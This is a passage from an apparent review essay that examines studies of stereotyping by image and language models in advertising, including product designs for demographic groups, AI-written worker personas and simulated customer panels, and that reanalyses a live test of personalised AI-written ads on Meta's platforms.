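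The judges also disagreed about the sex of the person in the ad. GPT-4o and InternVL usually preferred the version with a woman, and Qwen's model the version with a man, even for cars. No human audience rated the ads, so the experiment can't show whether any judge was right. The bread maker's final ad could show a man or a woman depending on which model the team used as judge, with no evidence about which sells more machines.

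Generated people may also be unusually good-looking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, using simple prompts that never mentioned beauty. Of the faces generated from prompts for a woman, 37% scored higher for attractiveness than the median professional fashion model. If the generators had drawn only fashion models, the figure would have been about 50%. A prompt for a "woman using a bread maker at home" is therefore likely to produce someone who looks fairly close to a model.

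The researchers then ran a simulated hiring exercise with 570 people. Those who had seen AI-generated faces chosen for being highly attractive rated the same job candidates, shown in real photographs, as less trustworthy and less hireable. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The AI-generated faces were an extreme selection, so everyday exposure to generated ads may have a smaller effect.

Other tests of 2026 models also find skews. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven image models, including GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Seedream 5, with prompts for emergency scenes that didn't specify anyone's sex or race. Both the person in trouble and the nearest bystander were mostly men, though the size of the gender skew varied widely between models. Emergencies are very different from kitchen scenes, so the study is better evidence that newer models still have strong defaults than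 that those defaults would put a man beside the bread maker.

Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model still in wide use, depicted White people in 70% of its images of high-income roles such as doctor, compared with 43% of its images of low-income roles such as janitor.

### Products designed for a group

An image model can stereotype customers even when it draws no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five image models to draw eight everyday objects, first with no customer named and then for each of nine groups, as in "car for women". They made 20 images per prompt, 8,000 in all, and used a vision model to record features such as colour and shape. The vision model's records matched a human check 92% of the time.

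One of the objects was a toaster, the closest to a bread maker. GPT Image-1 drew a silver toaster every time when the prompt named no customer, but 90% of its toasters for women were light pink. Flux.2 Pro also drew silver toasters by default, but 85% of its toasters for men were black. GPT Image-1 gave elderly people laptops with large keys, which some would welcome. Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro sometimes drew a menstrual cup when asked for a "cup for women".

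The study's headline figure is that in 26.6% of combinations (852 cases), all 20 images shared the same value for a feature, such as rose gold for women's laptops. That implies a total of about 3,200 combinations. Five models, eight objects, ten prompts and eight recorded features make exactly 3,200, so the count appears to include the prompts that named no customer. It also includes features such as whether the object has writing on it. Some of the uniformity, such as the silver toasters, therefore has nothing to do with demographics.

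Choi and colleagues didn't compare the designs with what buyers want, so strictly they measured only a difference between designs. Still, the most extreme results are hard to reconcile with real tastes. If 90% of women who buy laptops wanted rose gold, a set of 20 designs that reflected their wishes would be entirely rose gold only about one time in eight. For that to happen half the time, nearly 97% would have to want rose gold. The models' makers could argue that each prompt asked for one laptop, not a representative set, and that a model that gives the most popular answer will give it 20 times.

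Designs made with no customer named were closest to those for middle-aged and White people, and furthest from those for elderly people and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.22 for middle-aged people and 0.30 for elderly people. The researchers later repeated the test, for cars and laptops only, on Nano Banana 2, a Google image model from 2026. All 20 laptops it designed for women were rose gold.

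### Exaggeration and overall shifts in 1.5 million personas

In the largest study with a real-world benchmark, *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 US occupations. They compared the profiles with employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

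They separated two kinds of error that a single average would combine. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in one occupation and 70% in another. A model that shows 40% and 80% has *shifted* towards women in both occupations but kept the gap between them. A model that shows 10% and 90% has *exaggerated* the gap, although its average across the two is correct.

The models generally exaggerated how much one sex dominates an occupation, which is amplification in the strict sense. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same sex, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of profiles. Gemini's figure was 89%, still far more uniform than the real workforce.

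In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority sex among the model's personas was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those 27 put women in the majority in an occupation that men dominate. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. A company that expected AI to exaggerate stereotypes would predict the wrong sex for most of these personas.

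Across all occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the official figure and the share of Black workers was 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12. The loss was proportionally larger for Black workers, who started from a much smaller share and almost disappeared from many occupations. The models also exaggerated the share of some groups in particular occupations. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and the Asian share of DeepSeek's librarians was 82 points too high.

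Part of the White shortfall comes from a difference in counting. The official statistics also place Hispanic workers in a racial category, usually White, so their shares add up to more than 100%, while the models gave nearly everybody one label. If both had used one label per person, the four average errors would add up to roughly zero, but −31, −9, +17 and +12 add up to −11. About 11 points of the shortfall therefore reflect double counting in the benchmark, probably mostly in the White figure, which leaves a shortfall of some 20 points.

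Racially varied profiles can still be inaccurate. Gemini's were almost as mixed as the real workforce and far more mixed than the other models', but in a typical occupation its share of White workers was 44 percentage points too low, the largest error of the four models.

Three of the four models also left out the pay gap between men and women. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women, but these models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries. A company that used such profiles to judge what its female customers could afford would overestimate their budgets.

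### Where the stereotypes come from

Training data is a likely cause, because models learn from text and pictures in which marketers have already sorted products by sex. Kelly and colleagues cite work by Pessach and Poblete, who found that toys sold for girls on Amazon more often emphasised creativity and compassion, while toys for boys emphasised critical thinking and problem solving. A model that learned from such listings would repeat the split without anybody intending it.

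Agreement between models from different countries supports this explanation. The four models that wrote the worker profiles come from American, Chinese and French companies, yet all four showed too few White and Black workers and too many Hispanic housekeepers. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that Chinese image models over-represented White people even when the prompts were in Chinese. Shared web data would explain both results. Van der Linden and colleagues caution that they used one fixed prompt, so the models may instead share a sensitivity to its wording.

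Human feedback could then narrow the range of answers. After a model has learned from its data, companies usually ask people to compare pairs of its answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer. If 60% of raters prefer a bread maker ad with a woman to one with a man, the model earns the most approval by showing a woman every time. Companies usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which softens the effect. But each rater sees only one pair of ads, so they can't tell that the previous hundred ads also showed a woman.

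This mechanism is plausible, but none of the studies here tested it, because none compared the same model before and after feedback. The uniform sex of the worker profiles would fit this mechanism, but it would fit equally well with a model that had learned the right percentages and simply returned the most likely answer.

Companies also train or instruct models to show more diverse people, and these corrections can overshoot. Google's Gemini image generator became notorious in 2024 for drawing people of colour as Nazi soldiers. van der Linden and colleagues think similar tuning explains why Gemini 2.5 depicted most engineers as women and showed such a mix of races. They infer this from the pattern and from Google's public account of the 2024 episode. The same model depicted nearly every housekeeper as Hispanic, so such tuning, if it is the cause, can correct stereotypes about prestigious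 jobs and leave those about cleaners in place.

The wording of the request also matters, and it is the only cause that an AI company's customer controls. The share of men in AuraFlow's images fell from 84% to 62% when Llama 3 expanded the prompts for the same ad messages. Choi and colleagues reduced the differences between groups by 10.6% just by replacing "for women" and similar phrases with "designed for women".

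### Telling a model to avoid stereotypes

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Luca and colleagues repeated their shopping test with a request for unbiased answers that did not rely on stereotypes. The models' scores fell by only 0.008 on average, and they gave no answer for 2.2% to 7.1% of buyers, depending on the model. Gemma's list of the products most tied to women no longer included dough and cooktops, but it did include face makeup and skirts. Its list for men still included computer processors and now also included video games.

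The instruction probably had less effect than even these results suggest, or at least its effect is hard to isolate, because the new prompt also dropped the original's request that the models explain their guesses. The task also limits what an instruction can achieve, since nobody can guess a person's sex from a shopping list without relying on generalisations about what men and women buy. An honest response to the new prompt might have been to refuse every time.

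Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to their prompts for images of cars and sofas from three models, the cases with the largest differences between groups. The differences shrank by 30.9% on average, but for two of the models this was partly because the images became less varied.

| Image model | Change in differences between groups | Change in sameness within a group |
|---|---|---|
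| Flux.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

With GPT Image-1, the cars for men and the cars for women had been easy to tell apart but became nearly identical. Measuring only the gap between groups would count this as a success. The changes in sameness weren't statistically significant overall, so the ranking of the three models is less certain than the general warning against measuring only the gap. Asking for "a wide range of styles" had less effect, reducing the differences by 11.6%, hardly more than the harmless change in wording to "designed for".

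An instruction to avoid stereotypes also doesn't tell the model what to produce instead. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) considers prompts that steer an image model towards a stated demographic target, which somebody has to choose. If 40% of bread maker buyers are men, the kitchenware company could do this by hand, requesting a man in four prompts out of ten and a woman in the other six. This would set how many men appear, but not what they are shown doing, such as baking or reading the manual.

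### What a comparison with human-made marketing would settle

The kitchenware company's practical alternative to AI copy is to hire an agency, whose writers have stereotypes of their own. Kelly and colleagues leave a comparison with human-written descriptions to future work, and the studies of messages, slogans and product suggestions don't include one either. The comparison is worth making because when Aghazadeh and Kovashka made it for pictures, the results differed between race and sex and from one model to the next.

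In a fair version for text, researchers would give copywriters and several models the same product facts and ask each for an ad aimed at women, one aimed at men and one aimed at nobody in particular. The copywriters would need to work without AI, which is becoming harder to guarantee, so ads from before 2022 would make a useful second benchmark. Researchers would then compare how much the ads for women and men differ in each set. Suppose human writers mentioned the family in 60% of bread maker ads for women and 40% of those for men, while a model did so in 95% and 10%. The human gap would be 20 points and the model's 85, and the company could no longer say that the model merely reproduces copywriters' habits.

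The comparison wouldn't show whether either gap was justified. To find out, the researchers would have to ask real buyers what they want from a bread maker. If 45% of women and 42% of men cared about feeding a family, both sets of ads would be exaggerating the difference, and the agency's 20-point gap would be a poor standard.

It would also have to use current models. The text studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and others of a similar age, and providers have withdrawn some of the versions that wrote the worker profiles. The newest evidence, on Nano Banana 2 and the other 2026 image models, is about images, not text.

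Finally, the comparison should cover many companies at once. Different agencies will have different ideas about who bakes, so some of their ads will offset others, but companies that use AI may all get the same idea. The worker profiles written by three of the four models largely matched one another on the sex of the worker in each job. If enough companies use a model, its ads could leave shoppers with a narrower picture of who bakes, even if each ad is no more stereotyped than the average agency's.

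## Do simulated customers exaggerate differences between groups?

Before paying to run its AI-written ads, the kitchenware company could test them on customers simulated by another language model. This is useful only if simulated men and women differ about as much as real ones do. In most tests they differ more, but how much more depends on the question, the model and the details in the prompt.

### From a profile to a rating

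The safest way to choose the people in a simulated panel is to take them from a real survey, a method that *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) called silicon sampling. The panel then has the survey's mix of people, but the answers the model generates for them may still be wrong.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) includes a full prompt. It has the model role-play a consumer and lists ten facts about her, including that she is a 47-year-old Polish woman in a small town who has a paid job and is coping on her income. It then lists how much each of 21 things matters to her, such as caring for nature or having a good time. One question follows, with five possible answers and an instruction to return one of them and nothing else. For the next question, the model gets the same profile but no record of its last answer.

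For products, the usual question is how likely the person is to buy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Maier and colleagues compared three ways of getting a rating:

1. *Direct rating.* The model replies with a number.
2. *Follow-up rating.* The model writes a short answer, and a second request tells the same model to act as a rating expert and turn that answer into a number.
3. *Semantic similarity rating.* Software compares the short answer with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.

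Semantic similarity rating uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The software scores how close the answer is to each statement, subtracts the lowest of the five scores from all of them, and scales the results to add up to 100%:

probability of a rating = (its similarity − lowest similarity) ÷ total of these differences

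Suppose a simulated customer writes, "I'd probably buy it if it isn't too noisy," and the similarities to the statements for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.32, 0.36, 0.44 and 0.40. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.10. Dividing these by their total, 0.32, gives probabilities of 0%, 6%, 19%, 44% and 31%, and an average rating of 4.0. Maier and colleagues did this with six sets of statements and averaged the results.

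### Where simulated panels match real people

The first favourable evidence came from American elections. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model released in 2020, short first-person biographies of people who had answered a large election survey in 2012, 2016 or 2020. They measured how likely the model was to complete "I voted for..." with each candidate's name. The more likely name matched the person's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. The results for 2020 were as good as the others, although the model's training data ended in 2019.

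The biographies included each person's party and ideology, which makes a vote easy to predict. The match was 97% among strong partisans, but between 53% and 62% among independents who leaned to neither party, which is not much better than chance. In 2020 the correlation for those independents was only 0.02. Predicting who wants a bread maker is closer to this harder case, because few facts in a customer profile show whether somebody wants to bake.

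Argyle and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 reproduces the strength of the associations between people's characteristics and their answers. They gave it a person's answers to eleven survey questions, had it predict the twelfth, and used Cramér's V to compare the associations in the real and simulated data. The average difference was only 0.026, so this model did not generally exaggerate these associations. They did not claim that it could simulate a particular individual.

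Maier and colleagues compared simulated and real customers using 57 surveys of possible personal care products, each with 150 to 400 American respondents (9,300 in total). Most real people rated the products 4 or 5, while GPT-4o usually gave 3 when it had to give a number directly. With semantic similarity rating, the match between the simulated and real spread of ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is identical.

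Their 90% figure measures how well the simulated panels ranked the products, relative to how closely two samples of real people would agree. To estimate that agreement, the researchers randomly split each survey's respondents in half 2,000 times and measured how well the two halves' average ratings correlated across the 57 products. They then divided the correlation between simulated and real averages by that estimate. If the halves correlated at 0.70, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.63, not that 90% of the simulated customers gave the right answer.

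This is a good result, because the real averages were all close to 4 and hard to rank. However, Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new products. The match in the spread of ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each written answer produces a range of ratings. Even if every simulated customer wrote the same sentence, the panel would still appear to have varied opinions.

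Removing demographic details from the prompt lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's ranking score from 92% to 50%, although the overall spread of ratings became more realistic. When the prompt included these details, GPT-4o reproduced the lower interest of the youngest and oldest respondents, and both models gave lower ratings for people with money problems. GPT-4o responded too strongly to one of the income descriptions, possibly because it contained the words "in danger". Gender and region, two of the areas where the researchers advise caution, had little effect on real people's ratings.

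### Wider gaps between groups

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly with two public surveys. They used ten questions about American attitudes from the General Social Survey, asked between 2016 and 2024, and sixteen questions from the World Values Survey, asked in 63 countries. They gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama) real people's demographic profiles and had each model either choose one answer or give a probability for every option.

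The researchers compared the models with simple predictors that use no language model. One was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model matched it, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models did 11 to 22 percentage points worse.

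A company with a new bread maker may be unable to build such a table, because it would need thousands of real answers to the same question, and nobody has yet answered questions about the product. Maier and colleagues came closer to this situation by training a conventional prediction program on half of their surveys and testing it on products from the other half. It reached 65% of the ceiling for ranking products, while GPT-4o reached 88% without training on any of the surveys. A language model can therefore add information about a new product even if it adds none about a familiar question.

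Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index takes the share of variation in a model's answers that a trait explains (η²) and subtracts the same figure for real people. The largest gaps included confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans but up to about 67% in the models' answers. The share of real people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups. Political views also explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers about whether men should be the breadwinners and women the homemakers, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

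Exaggeration was typically much milder. The median index was between 0.03 and 0.10 for the American survey, depending on the model and prompt, and between 0.03 and 0.14 for the international survey, excluding one model that mostly failed to produce usable answers. Larger models did not exaggerate less, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku on both surveys.

Chen and colleagues then considered how a marketing team would use these results, looking at which group held an attitude most strongly and how far apart the highest and lowest groups were. When Sonnet gave single answers, it typically made the gap 2.3 times as wide as the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times as wide on the international ones. The researchers summarise the inflation across models as twofold to fourfold. Sonnet also misidentified the group with the strongest attitude in 50% of the American comparisons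 and 72% of the international ones. On one international question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, the gap between education groups was less than 5 points among real people and 74 points in the model's answers.

The models are probably not responsible for all of this. Chen and colleagues used only about 100 simulated people per question but calculated the real figures from the full surveys, and small samples exaggerate group differences whether the respondents are real or simulated. Suppose exactly 20% of people in each of seven political groups had great confidence in banks. If a researcher asked 14 real people from each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 30 points between the highest and lowest groups. Seven groups that had nothing to do with the answers would also appear to explain about 6% of the variation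 in a sample of 100. Chance can't account for the 67%, but its effect is as large as many of the median results. Small samples would also make any panel, real or simulated, pick the wrong leading group more often.

The wrong-group rate also gives near ties and serious errors equal weight. If 31% of young buyers and 30% of older buyers want a bread maker, choosing the older group loses very little demand. Chen and colleagues also define a more useful measure, the real demand lost by choosing the wrong group.

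### Reversed relationships and digital twins

Some simulations also get the direction of a difference wrong. Tigre and Souto cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who compared simulated answers with those of real respondents to an American election survey. They fitted the same statistical models to both sets of answers to estimate how people's characteristics related to their opinions. The estimates differed significantly for 48% of these relationships. In 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all the relationships, the direction was reversed.

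Bisbee and colleagues also found much less variety among simulated people with similar profiles than among real ones. This can mislead a company about how many people it needs to interview. In the invented bread maker survey, the real men's and women's ratings were 0.4 points apart, with a standard deviation of 1.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the company would need to interview about 140 men and 140 women. If it planned the study using the simulation's standard deviation of 0.3, it would interview about ten of each and probably miss the gap.

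More information about each person might restore the missing variety. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* using digital twins, simulations each built from one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
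|---|---|---|
| 500+ earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's on the scale provided, and correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people with similar demographics give ratings of 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full histories might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly. The extra information therefore helped mainly with ranking people.

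The twins varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also concluded that the twins relied too heavily on demographics, because their answers were closer to those of the demographics-only versions than to real people's. This is suggestive, but both versions used the same model and the same demographic facts, so some similarity was inevitable. The test doesn't measure whether the gaps between groups were wider among the twins than among real people.

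### Too alike within groups, too far apart between them

Critics of simulated customers say that the models make everyone in a group sound the same. They also say that the models exaggerate the differences between groups, a complaint that Chen and colleagues emphasise. Both can be true, because a model can understate the variation within groups while overstating the variation between them.

Suchecki and Florès measured the two parts separately. They paired each of 14,000 respondents to a European survey (500 from each of 28 countries) with one simulated person, then asked the simulated people 15 questions about subjects such as trust, politics, religion and climate change. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The sample is large enough to avoid the small-sample problem. In the table, a value of 1 equals the total variation in real people's answers to the same question.

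| Source of answers | Explained by the profile | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Customer profiles explained about three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, while the variation they didn't explain was only a third as large. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. Because variation is measured in squared units, the gaps between different profiles' typical answers were about 1.8 times as wide as in reality for Gemini and 1.6 times for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total variation was 0.87 times that of real people, so a company that looked only at the total would think its simulated panel was nearly as varied as real customers.

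Suchecki and Florès explain the pattern by comparing a model to a judge who works out what a typical person with a given profile would answer. Sarah's real neighbours with the same age, income and family would rate the bread maker anywhere from 1 to 5, but a hundred simulated Sarahs would all give roughly the typical rating. Repeating the questions adds little variety. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

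The profile explained 19% of the variation in real answers and about 70% of the variation in each model's own answers. Some of the variation in real answers is noise, since people misread questions and change their minds, but there isn't enough noise to close the gap. Even if half of the real variation were noise, the profile would explain only about 38% of the rest.

These results also cast some doubt on the idea that models exaggerate demographics in particular. The profiles contained 21 personal values as well as demographic facts, and the models relied most on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was about support for reducing income differences, the importance a person gave to equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers. It accounted for only 14% for real people, whose country mattered more. Overall, age, sex,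 income and other personal circumstances explained nearly four times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, but only 1.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini understated the effect of country.

If a bread maker panel's profiles contain only sex, age and family size, those details will probably influence the model's answers too much because it has little else to base them on. Adding "enjoys cooking" might reduce the gap between men and women, but it could then exaggerate the gap between keen and reluctant cooks. Leaving out a detail can also make another one more influential. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most important detail for each question, the next most important one became the main influence for 13 of the 15 questions.

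On some questions the models made groups too similar. On interest in politics, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of real people's. Because so many simulated people gave the same answer, the profile explained less variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. A company therefore can't correct simulated results by shrinking every gap between groups by the same amount, since some gaps are already too narrow.

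This evidence has limits. The prompts always put the personal values last, just before the question, which may have increased their influence. The questions were about social attitudes, not products, and both models are smaller than the strongest available.

### Richer data, retraining and overall averages

Supporters of simulated customers have three main replies to these findings. One is that the twins in Peng and colleagues' study had the wrong kind of information. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, giving three freely available models up to 766 facts and answers about each person. The best correlation with real people was 0.59, about three times the average Peng and colleagues found. On average, the spread of the twins' answers was 88% to 107% of the spread among real people, depending on the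 model.

This shows that rich data can help, but the test was easier than Peng and colleagues', which asked about new topics. Kinzinger and Hartmann held back 183 questions at random from the same survey that supplied the profiles, so other answers about someone's job or home could help predict a missing one. A realistic total spread also doesn't rule out stereotyping, as Gemini's results in the European study showed. And few kitchenware companies have hundreds of answers from each customer. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that firms could use loyalty schemes and repeat surveys, but purchase records contain much less information about why people buy.

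Another reply is that companies can fine-tune a model by training it further on real survey answers. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 overestimated what people would pay for a projector built into a laptop by a factor of about three. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the error, and the newer GPT-4o was close to the human figure without fine-tuning. But according to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the same line of research found that GPT could not meaningfully reflect different preferences across demographic groups. Peng and colleagues also built twins with two specialized models, one a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers and the other trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. Neither did better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1.

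The ordinary training that companies use to make models better assistants may be part of the problem. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Binz and colleagues, who found that this training, which follows the initial learning stage, systematically makes models less like people. This would fit the difference between Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3, which did not exaggerate associations, and the later chat models that did, though the comparison is loose because the prompts, questions and sample sizes also changed. Still, it suggests that a stronger assistant won't necessarily be a more realistic customer. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from real ones.

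The most modest reply is that companies should use simulated panels only for overall averages. Results for these are better but uneven. When Chen and colleagues asked models for probabilities instead of single answers, the overall distribution of answers to the American questions closely matched the real one. But Suchecki and Florès found that the average simulated answer was off by nearly half a standard deviation. Their simulated people were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and more willing to believe that others are helpful than real people were. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the typical error was about a third of a standard deviation, which they calculate is roughly the error from asking ten real people.

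Simulations predict answers to familiar questions better than answers to new ones. Tigre and Souto cite research in which a simulated poll came within about 4 points of the real result on a frequently polled question, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, simulated twins showed a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic version of the test but not in a new version, probably because the classic result was in the training data. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, by Morris and Leff, compared 2,000 American adults with a matched simulated sample and found that the simulation failed on both political and non-political questions, though the report comes from a polling firm with a commercial interest in that result.

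### Which decisions the evidence supports

The best-supported use is still screening early product ideas in familiar categories. Maier and colleagues attribute their success partly to the many online discussions of personal care products in the training data, and there would be no such discussions of a machine that does something new. Their models also exaggerated the differences between products' average ratings, so a large simulated lead for one design may be small in reality.

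Simulated panels also suit work where mistakes are easy to correct, such as finding confusing questions in a draft survey or collecting possible objections to a product. Argyle and colleagues proposed using such panels to plan research with people, and one of their studies cost $29 in model fees. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends the wider use of language models to simulate people, partly because real surveys have their own faults, such as people not replying.

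The evidence is much weaker for decisions about groups. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for comparing broad segments, but Chen and colleagues found that the models often identified the wrong segment. A careful company could check a simulated difference between men and women with real customers, but it shouldn't use the size of the gap to divide a budget. Predicting what one customer wants is harder still, and only the twins with hundreds of answers from the same survey have come reasonably close.

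No study has yet settled this question for consumer products. To settle it, researchers would need to show new products, absent from any model's training data, to at least 2,000 people each and hold back half of those people as a benchmark. They would then test simulated panels given only demographics, panels given purchase histories, and fine-tuned panels. For each version, they would report the gap between men and women, the spread within each sex, and η², alongside the same figures for real samples of equal size. They would also repeat the simulation with the answer options reversed, since Chen and colleagues found that this alone changed about 10% of answers to the American questions.

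Maier and colleagues could already answer part of this question with their data. Most of their surveys recorded age and gender, so they could calculate how much of the variation in real and simulated ratings each of these explains. They would need to use the written answers or a single rating from each simulated customer, because a range of ratings for each answer would hide how alike the customers were. The final step would be to sell the products and compare the simulated ratings with sales, because people who say they will buy a bread maker often don't, and a simulation that matched their survey answers perfectly would make the same error.

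## Why marketers and platforms keep using demographic assumptions

Sales are also the real test of personalisation by group. If an ad written for women sold women more bread makers than a good general ad did, the kitchenware company would have a reason to write one, even if the persona behind it was crude. A recent live test found no consistent gain from such ads, but it measured likes and shares, not sales. Marketers still have reasons to personalise, because AI models have made it almost free and the figures platforms report can make it look successful when it isn't.

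### A live test of AI-written ads

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran AI-written ads on Meta's platforms in Britain, with public funding from the European Research Council. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each wrote ads for 20 Guardian articles. Of these ads, 60 addressed a general audience and 720 were personalised for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 or adults aged 55 and over.

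The models personalised ads in three ways. A *tone* ad changes the style or addresses the group directly, a *theme* ad adds an idea that isn't in the article, and an *emphasis* ad highlights parts of the article that might appeal to the group. For an article about a hard hike in Corsica, the tone ad for women began "Women, escape the everyday!" The theme ad for men promised to make the reader stronger and more focused.

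GPT-4o scored the ads for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article, and the researchers kept the top-scoring ads for the hiking article only. Of the 780 ads, 13 ran, 12 personalised and one general. Another version had the same stock picture but no text. For each group, five versions ran for three days on equal budgets, each to a separate part of the audience. The table shows the share of people reached who interacted with the ad.

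| Version | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 26% | 21% | 24% | 13% |
| General ad | 21% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Tone | 27% | 20% | 26% | 14% |
| Theme | 26% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Emphasis | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall gain from any kind of personalisation, but one significant harm. Older adults responded poorly to the ad with a personalised tone, which addressed them as "Fellow adventurers (55+)".

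The table supports personalisation more than that summary does. The researchers' statistical model compared every version with the picture alone. Against the general ad, the tone ad did 6 points better among women and among young adults, and 5 points worse among older adults. Each of those gaps would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. The table allows twelve such comparisons, so one chance result wouldn't be surprising, but three are harder to dismiss. However, the picture alone did about as well as the tone ad among women and young adults, which suggests that the tone ad beat the general ad in those groups because the general text was weak.

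It also suggests that the words hardly mattered. If removing the text makes little difference, comparing different texts can't show much about personalisation. Giving each group a different picture might have produced larger gaps. The personalised texts were also fairly similar. The emphasis ads for men and women both promised an escape from the mental grind through physical challenge and beautiful scenery.

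The researchers also surveyed 800 people, 200 from each group, and asked them to choose between the general ad and the three written for their group. The general ad was the most popular among men and women (42% each) and young adults (37%). However, the three personalised ads split the remaining votes, and about half of the men and half of the women chose one of them. Older adults preferred the theme ad. When asked what people like them would prefer, 37.5% of older adults chose the tone ad, although only 22.5% had chosen it for themselves. Older people apparently share the belief that people their age want an ad about their age.

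### Why personalised ads looked cheaper

The results more visible to an advertiser were cost per action (here, the amount spent per interaction) and Meta's win rate, which uses thousands of simulated runs to estimate the probability that a version will have the lowest cost per action. In all four groups, a personalised version had the highest win rate. El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that the platform rewards personalised ads even when people don't respond to them more.

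Chance is a simpler explanation that also fits their figures. In each group, the version with the highest win rate also had the highest rate of interaction, but the gains were mostly too small for the researchers' model to distinguish from luck. Three of the five versions were personalised, so if all five had been equally good, a personalised one would still have come first 60% of the time in any one group, and about 13% of the time in all four.

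The margins were mostly small, too. Among women, the tone ad had a win rate of 30%, against 28% for the picture alone. Only the tone ad for young adults stood out, with a win rate of 88% and a cost of 10 cents per action, against 13 for the general ad. Of the twelve personalised ads, six cost less per action than the general ad for the same group, three cost the same and three cost more. A marketer who looked only at the winner in each group would see personalisation win every time, even though its advantage across all twelve ads was modest and uneven.

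The study has other limits. It tested one article on one platform, with models released in 2024, and newer models might write better ads of every kind. Meta's testing tool doesn't assign people to ads at random, so the results mix the effect of the wording with the effect of Meta's choice of who saw each ad. The ads promoted a free article, so the results may not carry over to paid products.

### Wording that changes who sees the ad

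El Fraihi and colleagues then ran the twelve personalised ads with no targeting, so that Meta could show them to men or women of any age in Britain. Each ad ran as 30 identical copies for 12 hours. The table gives the target group's typical share of the people reached. The share of women is 100% minus the published share of men.

| Ad written for | Picture only | Tone | Theme | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
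| Women | 37% | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| Men | 63% | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| Aged 18–24 | 41% | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| Aged 55+ | 14% | 8% | 8% | 15% |

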